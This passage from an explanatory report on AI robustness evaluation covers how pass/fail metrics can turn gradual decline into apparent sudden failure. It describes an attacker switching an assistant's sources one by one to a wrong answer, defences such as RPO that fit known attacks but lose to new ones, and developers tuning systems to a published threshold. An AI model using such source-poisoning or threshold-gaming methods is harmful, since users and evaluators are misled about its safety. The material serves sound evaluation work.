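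### Sudden drops that come from the scoring

A's score falls from 95% to 40% between two neighbouring tests. A drop like that may come from the system or from how the evaluator scores the trials. Researchers have debated the same question about sudden gains, where abilities seem to appear abruptly as language models get larger. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the debate to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, which listed 137 of these "emergent" abilities.

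In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. For example, a test might count a ten-digit answer as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time then gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. As its accuracy per digit rises to 70%, 90% and 99%, its score rises to about 3%, 35% and 90%. Steady improvement in accuracy per digit therefore looks like a sudden jump in arithmetic ability.

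*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case. If $Z_s$ is a continuous measure of performance for a model of size $s$, a pass/fail test reports

$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\},$$

the probability that performance exceeds some cutoff $\tau$. When $Z_s$ varies little between trials, $A_s$ can jump from near 0 to near 1 as typical performance passes the cutoff, however smoothly the model is improving. The paper recommends switching to a continuous score and separating easy cases from hard ones, because mixing them can also produce an apparent threshold.

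Some jumps remain even with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different stages of training on two sets of multiple-choice questions. It measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, a measure of error in the predicted probabilities. All three improved only once the model's general prediction error during training had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including the length and variety of the words a model produced, changed at the same point in training. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that both extreme positions are too simple, and that the answer depends on the task and on what the metric means for it.

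A smooth curve can also be misleading. When researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some runs may acquire an ability and others not, with few in between. Berti and colleagues count this as evidence that real jumps exist, although the average over many runs rises gradually. B's steady decline could likewise be an average over test scenarios that each collapse suddenly, but at different compromised fractions.

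A sudden drop matters for safety even when it results from the scoring. Suppose an assistant's ten sources all vote for the right answer until an attacker switches them, one at a time, to the same wrong answer. The right answer's lead shrinks steadily from ten votes to two after four sources have switched, and disappears with the fifth. The user sees only the final answer, so for the user the failure is sudden. But an evaluator who also recorded the lead would know after two or three switches that the system was getting close to failure. This is a good reason to publish a continuous measure alongside the pass/fail score when one is available.

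### Tuning to a published threshold

If buyers or regulators look at a single threshold, developers have an incentive to improve that number even if everything else gets worse. B's developer, for instance, might concentrate on defending against attacks that compromise 10% of the components, and end up with scores of 96%, 91%, 75%, 50% and 30%. The breakdown point at the 90% threshold would rise from 7.5% to 10.6%, but the system would be less safe at every tested fraction above 10%, with scores up to 34 points lower.

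A developer could also choose a favorable threshold without changing the system. A's developer would advertise the result at 90% and B's developer the result at 70%, and both figures would be accurate. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the threshold before anyone sees the results, but a developer could still train a system to do well at that threshold.

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism of time horizons. It argues that a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the trend, because METR assumes a particular shape for the curve. It also speculates that Anthropic's models did poorly on tasks of two to four hours because the company was reluctant to train them on cybersecurity. If so, a developer's choice of training material could noticeably change a model's horizon without changing its general ability as much. The post does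 not show that any company has done this on purpose.

There is better evidence that defences can be fitted too closely to known attacks. RPO, one of the 12 defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adds to the model's instructions a block of text that its designers optimised against a collection of earlier attacks. New attacks succeeded against it 96% to 98% of the time. For RPO and the two other defences that relied on added instructions, the researchers found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the defence.

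An evaluator can make tuning harder by using new attacks in each round and keeping the tested fractions secret. If B's developer knew only that the test could include any fraction up to 40%, they would have little reason to accept a 22-point loss at 30% for a three-point gain at 10%.
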